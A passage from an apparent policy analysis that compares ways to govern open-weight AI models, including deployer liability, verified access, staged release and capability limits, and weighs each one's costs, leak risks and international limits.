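| Verified access | Little effect | Helps if the provider also checks competence | Stops casual offenders until a copy leaks | Identity checks, delays and loss of anonymity |
| Host duties | Helps if the customer uploads the model and the host tests it | Labels and warnings could help considerably | Stops people who don't look elsewhere | Wrongful removals, and more work for small uploaders |
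| Deployer liability | Gives businesses a reason to test again | Probably the most effective | Almost none | Testing and insurance, which burden small firms most |

Deployer liability has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks for dealing with accidents and carelessness. It applies to any model, and regulators don't need to trace where the weights came from. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it already treats its models' inputs and outputs as untrusted, verifies model files and uses overlapping safeguards. A three-person veterinary practice cannot do all that, so the law should expect less of it, perhaps only a standard safety test after each round of fine-tuning. Hosts could help by displaying test results next to the download button.

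Verified access works better for a model on a server than for weights. If 500 approved organisations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking their copy of the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. On a server, the provider can withdraw one organisation's access without affecting the others. Verified access can therefore reduce refusals for defenders such as Hugging Face, but it is a poor way to protect weights that could be used to cause a catastrophe.

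Staged release helps the developer and its testers only if the delay is long enough for them to use. Moonshot waited 11 days between offering Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. According to the Center for AI Safety, British testers have found that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. A delay of several months would give software companies a real chance to fix flaws, but the developer would lose customers to rivals that released sooner.

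A capability limit is the only one of the five policies likely to keep a dangerous model from a determined person, but it also burdens everyone else the most. It seems justified where a mistake would be irreversible, as with a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic, but not for models whose main risks are spam or offensive text. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a way to reduce this burden. American developers would get an exemption from competition law to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

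An American limit would not bind developers in China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without a global agreement, an American developer that withheld its best weights would delay a determined hacker only until someone elsewhere published a comparable model, which would take four to seven months if the British estimate holds.
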